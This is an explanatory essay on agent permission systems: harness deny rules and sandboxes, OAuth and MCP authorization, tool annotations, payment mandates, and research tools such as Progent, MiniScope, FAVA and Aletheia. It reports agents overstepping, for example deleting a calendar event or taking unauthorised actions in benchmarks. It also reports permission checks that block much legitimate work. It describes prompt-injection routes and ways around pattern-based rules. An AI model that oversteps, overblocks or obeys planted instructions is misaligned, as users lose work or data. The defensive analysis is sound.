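Codex gives the model a description of its sandbox and approval settings. A change that Ahmed Ibrahim made to the open-source code in January 2026, recorded with the prompt file *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md*, shows that the harness builds this description directly from the sandbox and approval policies. Because the description comes from the same settings that Codex enforces, it is more likely to match them than one written by hand. A model that reads that the network is off can ask for access before it tries to download anything.

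Claude Code mostly doesn't tell the model about permission rules in advance. In the website project, the model learns of the ban on `git push` only when the harness blocks a push. If a rule denying a whole tool, such as `WebFetch`, is in place when the session starts, the tool is hidden from the model. But according to Anthropic, if the user adds the rule mid-session, the tool's description normally stays in the prompt for the rest of the session, and only the calls stop working. Removing the description would force the provider to reprocess the whole conversation, which takes time and money.

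Some permission modes do affect the model's instructions. Plan mode adds instructions to research and propose changes without making them. Auto mode adds instructions that encourage the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This may make overstepping more likely, since consulting the principal was associated with less overstepping in AuthorizationBench.

The developers can tell the agent about their ban by repeating it in CLAUDE.md. Claude Code delivers the file's contents as a user message, separate from its own system prompt, and doesn't enforce them. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less reliably. Repeating the ban also means maintaining it in two places. If the developers changed the deny rule but not CLAUDE.md, the model would have an outdated description.

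An instruction in a file also has to reach the model. Many projects keep their instructions in AGENTS.md, a file that several coding agents share. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if the working folder and the folders above it contain no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md (the user's general instructions for all projects don't count). So if a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md asking for short comments, Claude Code stops reading the team's AGENTS.md, including any prohibitions in it, in that developer's sessions.

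Instructions that the user gives only in conversation can also be lost, because when a conversation grows long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary that may omit them. It then reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so instructions in that file survive. The harness enforces deny rules throughout, regardless of what the model has read or what remains in its context.

### Matching text is not controlling effects

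The developers banned `git push *` to control what reaches the shared server, but the harness only compares the command's text with a pattern. The rule can therefore be too strict, blocking even `git push --dry-run`, which reports what a push would do without sending anything. It can also be too weak, because differently worded commands can have the same effect and whoever writes the pattern would have to foresee them all. Anthropic acknowledges that such a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

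A command's effect can also change while its text stays the same. `npm run build` runs whatever script the project currently stores under the name "build". Developers who approve this command are approving the name, so anyone who later edits the script changes what the agent is allowed to run.

Better patterns can't fully solve this. A shell command is a small program, and its effects depend on files, stored values and other programs that its text only refers to. No general method can work out everything a program will do from its text alone. Both harnesses therefore handle commands more cautiously when they are hard to analyse. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval when it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Codex splits only simple chains of commands into their parts and treats anything more complicated as a single command, so a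 rule that allows one part can't approve the rest.

Text rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes. An agent that pushes its work out of habit will probably write the usual command, which the rule will block. The rules are less reliable when a model looks for another way to finish its task, or when an attacker has influenced the model's commands.

A sandbox controls some effects directly, because the operating system intercepts attempts to write a file or open a connection, however the agent worded the command. Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind for shell commands. When it is on, most commands run inside it without a prompt by default, although an ask rule for a specific command still triggers one. But the sandbox controls only access to files and connections, so if the agent is allowed to contact a server, the sandbox doesn't distinguish between sending documentation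 there and sending customer records.

The same problem arises outside the shell. Suppose Dana's assistant ran in Codex and used an outside server's tool to delete calendar events. Codex always asks for approval before using a tool that the tool's maker has labelled destructive. If the deletion tool had that label, Codex would ask about every deletion, whether Dana or Tomas had created the event. In Claude Code, Dana could deny the tool by name, but then the assistant couldn't delete her own events either. Claude Code can also block calls that contain a particular value, but a request to delete event 4182 doesn't include the name of the person who created it. To enforce Dana's rule, a hook would have to look up who created each event before allowing the deletion, or the calendar service itself would have to refuse the deletion.

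## How do access tokens and protocols carry permission?

Permission rules and sandboxes control the agent's side of an exchange. The service that receives a request, such as a mail provider, has no access to the rule file on Dana's computer, so it needs its own way to determine whether to carry out the request. Most services check an *access token*, a string that the agent's software attaches to each request.

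### Tokens and scopes

Most of these tokens follow a standard called OAuth. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to print photos she stores on another site. Without OAuth, she has to give the printing service her password, which lets it do anything on the photo site that she can. To stop it, she has to change the password, which also shuts out every other service that uses it.

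OAuth replaces the password with a token and adds an *authorization server*, which the photo site trusts to issue tokens. The printing service sends the owner to this server, where she logs in and approves the request. The server then issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to the photo site. The photo site checks the token before it hands over any photos. The printing service, which OAuth calls the *client*, never sees the password. When Dana connects her assistant to her mailbox, the harness is the client and the mail provider takes the place of the photo site.

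Each token has a lifetime and a *scope*, meaning the kinds of access it covers. The client requests scopes as short strings, such as `files:read`, and the service defines what each string covers. Google's list of Gmail scopes describes `gmail.send` as "Send email on your behalf" and `gmail.readonly` as permission to view messages and settings.

Some of Google's scopes make useful distinctions. An app with `gmail.modify` can read, write and send mail, but it can't permanently delete a message without first moving it to the trash. If Dana's calendar offered a similar scope, she could let the assistant clear events without letting it erase their notes for good. But the service decides which distinctions are available. Every Gmail scope that lets an app write drafts also lets it send mail, so no token can limit the assistant to drafting replies for Dana to send herself.

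Hardt notes that the client usually cannot read the token it passes along. The harness specifies which scopes to request, but they reach the model only if the harness puts them in the prompt. Otherwise a scope is enforced but the agent cannot read it, much like a deny rule in Claude Code.

### From a refused request to a wider token

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches files, and an MCP client inside the harness calls them. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) lists the next as due on 30 March 2027.

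Suppose Dana's assistant needs the notes for Friday's project review, which are on a file server that it has never used. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange would go as follows:

1. The client requests the notes without a token. The server refuses with the error code 401. Its reply names the scope that the request needs, `files:read`, and links to a document about the server.
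2. The client reads the document to find out which authorization server issues tokens for this file server. It then identifies itself there, preferably with a web address at which its maker publishes its details.
3. The client opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. Dana logs in and approves `files:read`. The authorization server returns a code, and the client exchanges it for a token after checking that the reply came from the server it expected.
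4. The client repeats its request with the token. The file server checks that the token was issued for this server in particular, and returns the notes.
5. Later, the assistant tries to edit the notes. The server refuses with the code 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and names the scope `files:write`.
6. The client goes back to the authorization server and requests both scopes. Dana approves again, and the client retries the edit with the new token.

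The check in step 4 prevents one kind of confused deputy problem. An MCP server must reject tokens issued for other services and must not pass them on, so nobody can use the server to exercise authority meant for another service.

Dana's only part in this exchange is to approve or refuse. The server names the scopes, and the client must treat them as authoritative for the current request. If the server's first refusal names no scope, the client requests every scope on a list that the server publishes. Under the specification, this list is meant to cover only basic use, but the server's operator writes it. The operator has therefore estimated in advance how much access tasks like Dana's will need, without knowing about her task.

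The final step, called *step-up authorization*, only adds scopes, because a server may name only what the current request needs, and a client that then asked for `files:write` alone could lose its permission to read. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents the rule as support for long-running agents that discover what they need as they work. But after editing one set of notes, Dana's assistant can edit other files too, for as long as the token and its renewals last. OAuth lets a client ask for a narrower token when it renews one, but the client has little reason to do so.

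Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may also show each client only the tools its scopes permit. If the file server did this, the assistant would see no editing tool after step 4 and would probably never reach step 5. Dana would get fewer approval requests, but the assistant might conclude that the notes can't be edited.

These rules don't cover every server, because authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own computer and talks to the client directly is supposed to take its credentials from the local environment instead. The rules have also changed often, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow the current ones.

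### When nobody is at the browser

Steps 3 and 6 need Dana at her browser. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge that MCP authorization is built around a person approving access in a browser, but requests increasingly come from agents that run in the cloud for an absent user or hand narrower authority to sub-agents. They plan a standard way for servers to recognise such agents. They also want to tie each token to a secret key that its holder must prove it has, because anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it.

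An MCP extension that became stable in June 2026 lets a company decide centrally which servers its staff can use, as Carleton (2026) explains in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. An employee logs in once and finds the servers connected, without approving each one. This spares people repeated consent screens that they would probably stop reading, but it means that an administrator decides what Dana's assistant can reach before Dana has given it any work. The administrator can judge whether a mail server is safe to connect, but cannot know whether Dana wants anything sent on Friday.

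A company can also place a gateway between its agents and outside servers. In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, each request carries the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers can also have clients copy some of a call's arguments into the header. The specification's example is a database tool whose calls name a region. A gateway could use the region to limit an agent to European data.

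### What tool annotations tell the client

A scope limits what a client can do on a server. A *tool annotation* is a label that a server attaches to a tool to describe its behavior, so that the client can decide whether to ask the user before calling it. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project described the four behavioral labels:

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a client might do |
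|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | It changes things | Skip the confirmation if the tool only reads |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something | They can | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It isn't | Retry after a failure if repeating is safe |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | It does | Treat what comes back as untrusted |

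The defaults are set for the worst case, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. But many servers attach no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A client can't rely on these labels because the server writes them for its own tools. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then use it to delete files, and a careless developer can get a label wrong. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for one of the Model Context Protocol's software kits, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server.

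Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it knows it can't trust. One answer is that trust depends on who runs the server. A company can use the labels on its own internal servers to decide which calls need approval, and ignore those on a server that somebody found online. In practice, according to the March post, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it. Wrongly labeling a tool destructive also does less harm than wrongly labeling it harmless, since the first leads to an unnecessary approval request and the second could lead to the user losing their files. A client could reasonably act on an untrusted server's warnings and ignore its reassurances, although this goes further than the documentation recommends.

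Even an accurate label describes only the tool, so it can't separate Dana's events from Tomas's. Risk also depends on the combination of tools an agent has. The March post discusses the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone. But if the agent can also read invitations from strangers and send messages, a stranger can plant instructions in an invitation that get the agent to find and forward private mail. Five proposals for further annotations were open in March, some meant to help clients notice such combinations. The post recommends asking whether each proposal is a hint or a contract. If a label is useful only when it is true, something such as a scope or a sandbox should enforce it.

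### "Only to my team, only about Friday"

Suppose Dana now lets the assistant email her colleagues about the change of plan, and tells it to write only to her team and only about Friday. She uses Gmail, so the harness requests the `gmail.send` scope. That scope lets the assistant write to anyone about anything, and no other scope Google lists restricts the recipients or the subject.

Software could check the first half of Dana's instruction. Given a list of her team's addresses, the mail service could refuse messages to anyone else. But a scope is a fixed string that the service defines in advance. To express Dana's limit as a scope, Google would have to create one for every team of every user and update it whenever somebody joined or left. A hook in Dana's harness could enforce the limit more easily, provided that the assistant has no other way to send mail.

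The second half is harder to check because no field in an email records whether the message is about Friday. The assistant might write to Tomas, "I can't make the review on Friday. Could we use Monday to go through the budget instead?" Most people would probably accept this, although half of the message concerns the budget. If Tomas replies that he would rather meet on Thursday, the assistant could answer without mentioning Friday and still be on the same errand. A filter that looked for the word "Friday" would block that answer but allow a message to the whole team about Dana's dentist appointment on Friday. A person or a model has to read each message and judge whether it fits what Dana meant by "about".

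### Permissions with fields

Other parts of OAuth can carry more detail than a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, point out that a scope can express "read access to the profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their format lets the client send a structured description of the access it wants. The authorization server shows the description to the user, and if the user approves, issues a token tied to it. For Dana's mail, the description might look like this made-up example:

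```json
[{
  "type": "https://mail.example/message",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["tomas@example.com", "priya@example.com"],
  "valid_until": "2026-12-11",
  "topic": "Friday afternoon"
}]
```

The mail service could enforce the first four fields by comparing strings and dates. If it also accepted the `topic` field, it would still have to interpret the words "Friday afternoon" for every message. Dana's harness can't add the field on its own, because the authorization server must refuse any type or field it doesn't know. The provider therefore decides in advance which limits its users can state.

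The format suits payments well. In Lodderstedt and colleagues' example, the client asks to pay €123.50 to Merchant A at a given account number. The amount, payee and account determine the transfer almost completely, so little is left to interpret. Very few of Dana's requests to her assistant are specified this fully.

A structured request can also cover more than its author meant. When one object lists several values in several fields, the client receives every combination of them. A developer who wants a client to read contacts and write photos therefore has to send two separate objects. A single object that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" would also let the client write to the contacts. Combining the two requests would be an easy mistake to make, and a user who approves the result on a consent screen may not notice it.

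There is also no standard way to tell whether one request is for broader permission than another. Permission to write may or may not include permission to read, depending on the service's own rules. This becomes a problem when an agent passes part of its authority to a sub-agent, because whoever issues the sub-agent's token has to verify that it is narrower than the original.

Rich Authorization Requests have been a Proposed Standard since May 2023, meaning they passed review by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. MCP's core authorization rules still use scopes and don't build on the richer format. One obstacle to wider use is that a client has to learn separately which fields a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that services publish this information and indicate which details were missing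 when they refuse a request. An agent could then correct its request much as the MCP client does in steps 5 and 6, and here too the service would determine what the agent asks for next.

### Tokens made for delegation

An ordinary OAuth token shows a service that a user approved some piece of software. It doesn't necessarily identify which agent is acting, or show that an agent is acting at all. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials to address this. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and describes its properties. The third, the *delegation token*, refers to the other two and records that this user has authorised this agent, within certain limits and until a certain date. A service that receives all three can verify which user authorised the agent and refuse any request outside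 the limits.

South and colleagues recognise that people prefer to state limits in ordinary language, but that software enforces structured limits more reliably. They suggest translating the ordinary-language limits into structured ones that people can inspect. The delegation token would then protect the structured limits from tampering, but it can't show whether the translation was right.

Several proposals at the IETF would bind a token more closely to a piece of work. *Transaction Tokens*, by Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, describes a short-lived token that accompanies a single request as it passes between a company's internal services. The token preserves the request's important details and the identity of whoever started it, so that a service late in the chain can't change them unnoticed. Early versions included a field for the request's purpose. An extension by Raut would add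 which agent is acting and for whom. A proposal by Liu, Zhu and colleagues would record the user's original prompt next to the operation the agent derived from it.

Such tokens could have helped Dana. A token for clearing one afternoon would expire when the afternoon ended, whereas `files:write` might last for months. If the assistant deleted the one-to-one, she could compare her request with the operation the assistant derived from it and see where it went wrong. But putting "free up my Friday afternoon" in a token would not make it any less vague than it was in the chat, even with proof that the request was genuine.

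At the start of 2026, all three proposals were *Internet-Drafts*, not standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Anyone can post an individual draft, as Raut and Liu and colleagues did, and the IETF doesn't endorse it by hosting it. A working group may later adopt a draft, as one did with *Transaction Tokens*, but even an adopted draft can change or be abandoned. Developers often build on drafts anyway. For example, MCP requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, and the version its specification cites is a working-group draft.

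### Signed payment mandates

The most developed attempt to record what a user wanted comes from the field of payments. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user, the shop and the bank all need to know whether the user authorised the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of that authorisation. AP2 centres on *mandates*, which are digitally signed records whose signatures become invalid if anyone alters them.

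The protocol distinguishes purchases by whether the user is present. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find an office chair and stays to see the result. The shop signs a cart listing the exact chair and price, and Dana approves and signs the same cart. This signed cart, called a *cart mandate*, leaves almost nothing to infer about what she agreed to buy. The card network and the bank receive a separate *payment mandate*, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

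Now suppose Dana wants a black office chair for less than €200, and asks the assistant to buy one when the price drops. She won't be there when it does, so she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. The mandate can restrict the purchase to certain shops or products, require that the chair be refundable, and set an expiry date. It also contains a description, in ordinary language, of what she wants. In the version that Google first published, the shopping agent writes this description and the user confirms it.

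Having the agent write the description is sensible, because Dana can see how the assistant understood her before it spends anything. The assistant still has to infer what she wants, but if it writes "black leather office chair" and she doesn't want leather, she can correct it. However, she can correct only what she notices. A week later the assistant finds a chair for €189, plus €25 for delivery. The limit in the description is "under €200", with nothing about delivery. The shop is on her list, the chair is refundable and the mandate hasn't expired, so every check that software can perform succeeds. The signature proves that Dana approved the words "under €200", which is good evidence for the bank against anyone who claims the limit was €500, but it doesn't establish whether she would have paid €214 including delivery.

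AP2 therefore lets users choose between two mandates with different drawbacks. A cart mandate is precise, but Dana has to wait for the result and check it, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over. With an intent mandate she doesn't have to wait, but the assistant has to apply her description to a product she hasn't seen. A more detailed description would bring the intent mandate closer to the cart mandate's precision, but Dana would have to think more about which chair she wants.

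### Rules from a website

The permissions described so far come from the principal, or from someone who manages access on the principal's behalf. Website owners also have preferences about what visiting agents do. For decades they have used a `robots.txt` file to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar file for agents, `agent-permissions.json`. Because agents also click buttons and fill in forms, the file covers actions as well as pages. One part contains rules that software can check, such as a ban on submitting a particular form. Another contains guidelines in ordinary language for preferences that are hard to express as such rules. The file can also point agents to an interface made for programs, if the site has one.

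Marro and colleagues argue that sites currently have little choice but to block all agents or let them all in. With a manifest, a site could admit agents that follow its rules and concentrate on blocking the rest. Like `robots.txt`, the manifest cannot enforce its own rules. An agent whose developer ignores the manifest can still press every button the site shows it.

The guidelines also create a conflict for the agent, because they are instructions from a website, and developers train models to distrust such instructions. A harness could let the file restrict the agent but not grant anything without the user's consent, which is how Claude Code treats the rules in somebody else's project. An attacker who controlled the file could then stop the agent from doing its work but couldn't direct it to do something else.

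A website may also permit an action that Dana would not want. Suppose her dentist's website has a manifest that lets agents cancel appointments but requires a person to confirm any new booking. If the assistant wants to move her Friday appointment to Monday, it can cancel the old one by itself but needs Dana's confirmation to book the new one. The clinic allows the cancellation, but Dana might object strongly if she wanted Friday afternoon free so that she could go to the dentist.

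## Who writes the policy, and can a model write it?

To write a good policy, an author needs to know both what the principal wants and what the tools can do. Dana knows why she wants Friday afternoon free, but she may not know that deleting an event erases its notes. Her company's administrator knows the calendar software but not what Dana wants. The vendor that makes the assistant knows its own product but doesn't know Dana or the administrator. A model can read both Dana's request and the tool descriptions, but it has to infer what she meant.

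### The user, the administrator and the vendor

Users who do write rules often want things that a simple list of permissions can't express. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) examined instruction files for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md, in public software projects. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. Over 40% contained nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to one official service. An allow rule that matches the text of a command can't check whether the tests have passed.

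Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that administrators can't list every operation an agent might need, because agents put together new ones as they work. They propose reusing the permissions a company already has and narrowing them for each delegation. An employee's assistant, for example, would start with her access to documents. This saves a lot of writing, but the inherited permissions describe what the employee may do, and she wants her assistant to do only a small part of that.

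An administrator can also forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, but a rule for a whole department can easily be too broad. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, wrote three such rules for a fictional company. One of them barred any agent that could read uploaded files from making web requests, because such an agent could leak a file. Every department's agents could read uploaded files by default. When Noyan applied the rules to the departments' standing permissions, this one blocked 28 of the 90 legitimate tasks in the data and analytics department, and none of the 28 involved an uploaded file.

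Many users accept the vendor's policy instead of writing their own. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who connect services such as Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude approve a fixed set of permissions once, and later calls go ahead without another prompt. It also identifies six real connectors that held more permissions than they needed. This is not surprising, since a vendor that writes one set of permissions for everybody has to satisfy its most demanding users.

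### Progent's rules on tool calls

If none of these people can write a policy for each request, a model might be able to. *Progent*, *MiniScope* and *FAVA* describe systems that combine a model with conventional software but differ in how much they leave to the model.

*Progent* (2025) describes a language for rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against the rules before the call runs. A rule for Dana might allow `send_email` if every recipient's address ends in `@example.com`. The check always gives the same result for the same call, whatever reasons the agent gives. But like a Claude Code rule, it can't determine from an event number whether Dana or Tomas created the event.

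People can write these rules by hand, or a model can derive them from the user's task and revise them as the work proceeds. Revision is risky because text planted in an email might cause the model to loosen the rules. Progent therefore classifies each revision as narrower or wider using a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If such a call exists, the revision is wider and needs approval, as Zhou and Zhang note.

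This protects Dana against later changes to the policy, but not against a first policy that allows too much. If the model's first policy lets the assistant delete any event she created, deleting the one-to-one with the new employee isn't an expansion, so the solver won't flag it.

### MiniScope's smallest set of scopes

MiniScope works with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent first submits a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that permits all of them:

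$$\min \sum_{s} c_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in S_i} x_s \ge 1 \ \text{ for every planned call } i$$

Here $x_s$ is 1 if MiniScope requests scope $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $S_i$ is the set of scopes that would permit call $i$. The penalty $c_s$ is the number of different operations the scope permits, so a broad scope has a larger penalty than a narrow one.

Combining the narrowest scope for each call can permit more operations than necessary when calls accept more than one scope, as 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar do. Suppose a plan has two calls, and the narrowest scope for each permits ten operations, for a total of 20. If a third scope covers both calls and permits only 12 operations, requesting that scope alone grants less access.

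MiniScope describes any new scopes to the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse them. In one example, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying to it. The agent's revised plan needs full access to the mailbox, which the user can refuse because the task was only to reply. If the user had already granted full access, nothing would stop the deletion. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

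The solver chooses scopes better than a language model does. When Zhu and colleagues gave language models this task, proprietary models found the smallest set of scopes in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%.

But the smallest set depends on how one measures size. Under MiniScope's default measure, a scope that permits one irreversible deletion counts as smaller than one that permits ten harmless read operations. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, but then somebody has to decide how bad each operation is. There is also often no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and found more than one least-privilege answer for 29.8–33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft's main interface and 3.2% of Google's. The competing answers always authorised different operations, so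 choosing between them means deciding which extra powers matter less. Microsoft's sensitivity scale is little help, because it gives the same level to a grant that covers 355 operations and one that covers 11.

MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If the agent plans to delete the one-to-one, MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that allow it to do so.

### FAVA's form and solver

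In FAVA, a model turns the request into a structured form, which ordinary code and a solver then process. The form has five main fields: what the user intends, which data and resources are involved, which actions the agent may take, what must happen first, and where information may go. Each entry points to the words or events that support it.

Ordinary code converts the form into a graph of data, tools and destinations, with links that show how information moves between them. Labels such as "secret" spread along the links, so a summary of a secret file is also secret unless a trusted tool has removed the sensitive parts. Before each action with outside effects, the solver checks the graph against a policy. For example, this condition keeps secrets off the network:

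$$\neg\,\bigl(H[v,\text{secret}] \wedge A[v,\text{net:send}]\bigr) \quad \text{for every node } v$$

$H[v,\text{secret}]$ means that secret data has reached step $v$, and $A[v,\text{net:send}]$ means that the step has permission to send data over the network. Similar conditions can express the rules about order that developers like to write, such as requiring the tests to pass before the agent records a version.

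The solver's verdict is provably correct for the graph. But the graph is built from the model's form, and Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee starts only after this step.

In the reported tests, FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. It blocked 631 of 638 unauthorised actions but allowed only 94 of 163 legitimate ones. Of these 94, 91 came from two smaller sets of cases, and in the larger of those two the benchmark itself supplied labelled evidence about what had happened. On the other two sets, which had 576 cases between them, FAVA allowed 3 of 72 legitimate actions and made 500 correct decisions, four fewer than if it had blocked everything.

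Zhang and colleagues trace the errors mainly to the model's form. In one case, a user asked the agent to send an apology that quoted an offensive remark. The model labelled the quotation as new abuse, so FAVA blocked the apology. In another, the model missed a project's testing requirements, and the solver approved an action that broke them. FAVA also blocks an action whenever the form marks the task as sensitive or ambiguous, even if the solver finds no violation, which makes false blocks more common. The solver typically took less than a thousandth of a second per check, while turning a request into a graph took about 19 seconds on average.

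### Friday afternoon in a pipeline

The three systems fit together fairly naturally. Suppose Dana's company combines them, and Dana types "free up my Friday afternoon". The three rules she wrote for the assistant are in force, and one lets it delete events she created.

| Step | What happens | Who interprets the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill in the form | A model writes that the goal is no events after noon on Friday, and that the allowed actions are "decline" and "delete" | The model |
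| 2. Plan | The agent plans to decline the project review and delete the one-to-one | The agent |
| 3. Choose scopes | A solver picks the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan | Nobody |
| 4. Ask Dana | Dana sees "edit events on your calendar" and approves | Dana, if she thinks about it |
| 5. Check each call | Code compares each call with the form and with Dana's rules, and finds no conflict | Nobody |
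| 6. Run the calls | The calendar removes the one-to-one and its notes | Nobody |

The model turns Dana's words into permissions in the first step. If it had written "decline" and "move", the check in step 5 would have stopped the deletion. That version of the form and the one the model actually wrote are both valid, and the model could cite "free up" as evidence for either. The solver can't tell which one Dana meant, because it only checks actions against the form it is given.

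Dana couldn't catch the mistake in step 4 from what the system shows her. If the calendar has one scope for moving and deleting events, she sees the same description whichever word the model chose. Showing her the form itself would work better, because she could answer "Delete your one-to-one with the new employee, including its notes?" in a few seconds without understanding scopes. This would resemble the signed cart in Google's payment protocol, with the same drawback that she has to be there to read it.

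A model that writes the policy before it sees the user's data is harder to trick than one that writes it later, but it knows less about the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent for which a model predicts the necessary permissions before it sees any of the project's files, so text planted in a file can't influence the result. If Dana's model filled in the form before it saw her calendar, no stranger's invitation could affect what it wrote. But it also wouldn't know about the dentist's appointment, so it couldn't ask whether she wanted to keep it.

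### How good are the policies that models write?

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic tasks for coding agents. For each task, a model sees the instruction and the environment, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. The benchmark scores each policy for *sufficiency* (it grants everything the task needs) and *tightness* (it grants nothing else). Programs also check whether an agent can finish the task under the policy and whether an attack can succeed.

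Frontier models often wrote policies that both omitted files the task needed and granted access to sensitive files it didn't, so a stricter or looser instruction wouldn't fix the problem. More reasoning didn't fix it either, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Some models settled on broad policies that left sensitive files exposed, and others on tight policies that broke the task.

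Yan and colleagues think it is difficult to find every file the task needs and reject every file it doesn't at the same time. They therefore have the model first simulate the task step by step and list everything it might need, then check whether each entry is necessary. Attacks became less successful for every model they tested, and models whose policies had been too strict completed up to 15.8% more of the tasks that involved sensitive files.

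AuthBench can score policies because the right permissions for a software task are mostly a matter of fact. If a test script reads a settings file, an agent without access to that file can't run the test. Dana's request has no comparable set of correct permissions to score against. Some evaluations of per-task permissions skip the writing step. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests whether a secure operating-system kernel can restrict agents to the permissions their tasks need. The study takes those permissions from the benchmark's solutions, reasoning that these are "what a careful author would grant". It can show how well the kernel enforces a good policy, but it doesn't test whether anyone would have written that policy.

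### Removing a permission to see whether the task needs it

One can test whether a task needs a permission by removing it and seeing whether the task still succeeds, instead of asking a model. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to detect malicious instruction files in software projects. In the paper's main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and a file in the project contains an instruction for the agent to upload an archive to an outside server before it finishes.

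A model first translates the file's instructions into separate permissions, in this case to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, leaving out a different one each time. The agent sees the same instructions in every run. If the renamed function passes its tests both with and without the connection to the server, the task didn't need the connection, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. Before flagging the file, Aletheia checks that removing the permission reduces access, since another permission might cover the same file or server.

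Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. But Shi and colleagues used the same task throughout, renaming a function, which doesn't require uploading anything. A harmless file that explains how to publish a release would also require permissions that the renaming task doesn't need.

The method also doesn't produce a minimal set of permissions. If an agent has two editing programs and needs one of them but not both, testing each separately marks both as unnecessary. A failed run is also weak evidence that the missing permission was needed, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

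For Dana's request, the test would need a copy of her calendar and a definition of success. If success means that no events remain on Friday afternoon, the assistant can succeed without permission to send mail, so that permission looks unnecessary. But then nobody tells the customer that the call is off. Whoever defines success has to decide whether freeing the afternoon includes telling people, which is the same question the model faced when it filled in the form.

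### Intent contracts

A model can also interpret the request at every step instead of writing one policy at the start. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the model that plans the work no tools. For each step, it submits a contract containing a goal of at most 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, and limits on where the step may write files or send data. Code checks that the quotation is genuine. A smaller model, which the researchers assume will try to follow the user, compares the contract with the user's messages and writes the tool call.

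The smaller model can carry out part of a step and leave the rest, whereas a reviewer who sees a finished command must approve or refuse all of it. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the planner believe that the user had also asked for harmless extra work. The system completed the real task in 27 of 30 runs with contracts, and in 16 with a reviewer who saw the planner's goal and quotation next to each command. The contracts also left a useful record, because every object the system changed in the main experiment was named in the goal of the contract responsible for the change.

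The contracts didn't keep the system within its authority any better than ordinary review did. In 96 vaguely worded operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services, the contract system took unauthorised actions in 10 runs, as did a system whose reviewer saw only the user's words and the command. The planner alone, with direct access to the tools, did so in 15. When the reviewer also saw the planner's goal, the number fell to 2, but mostly because that system prevented work. It changed anything in only 9 runs. After the researchers clarified some terms in the tasks, every arrangement still hit a wrong target in 40–49% of the runs in which it changed something.

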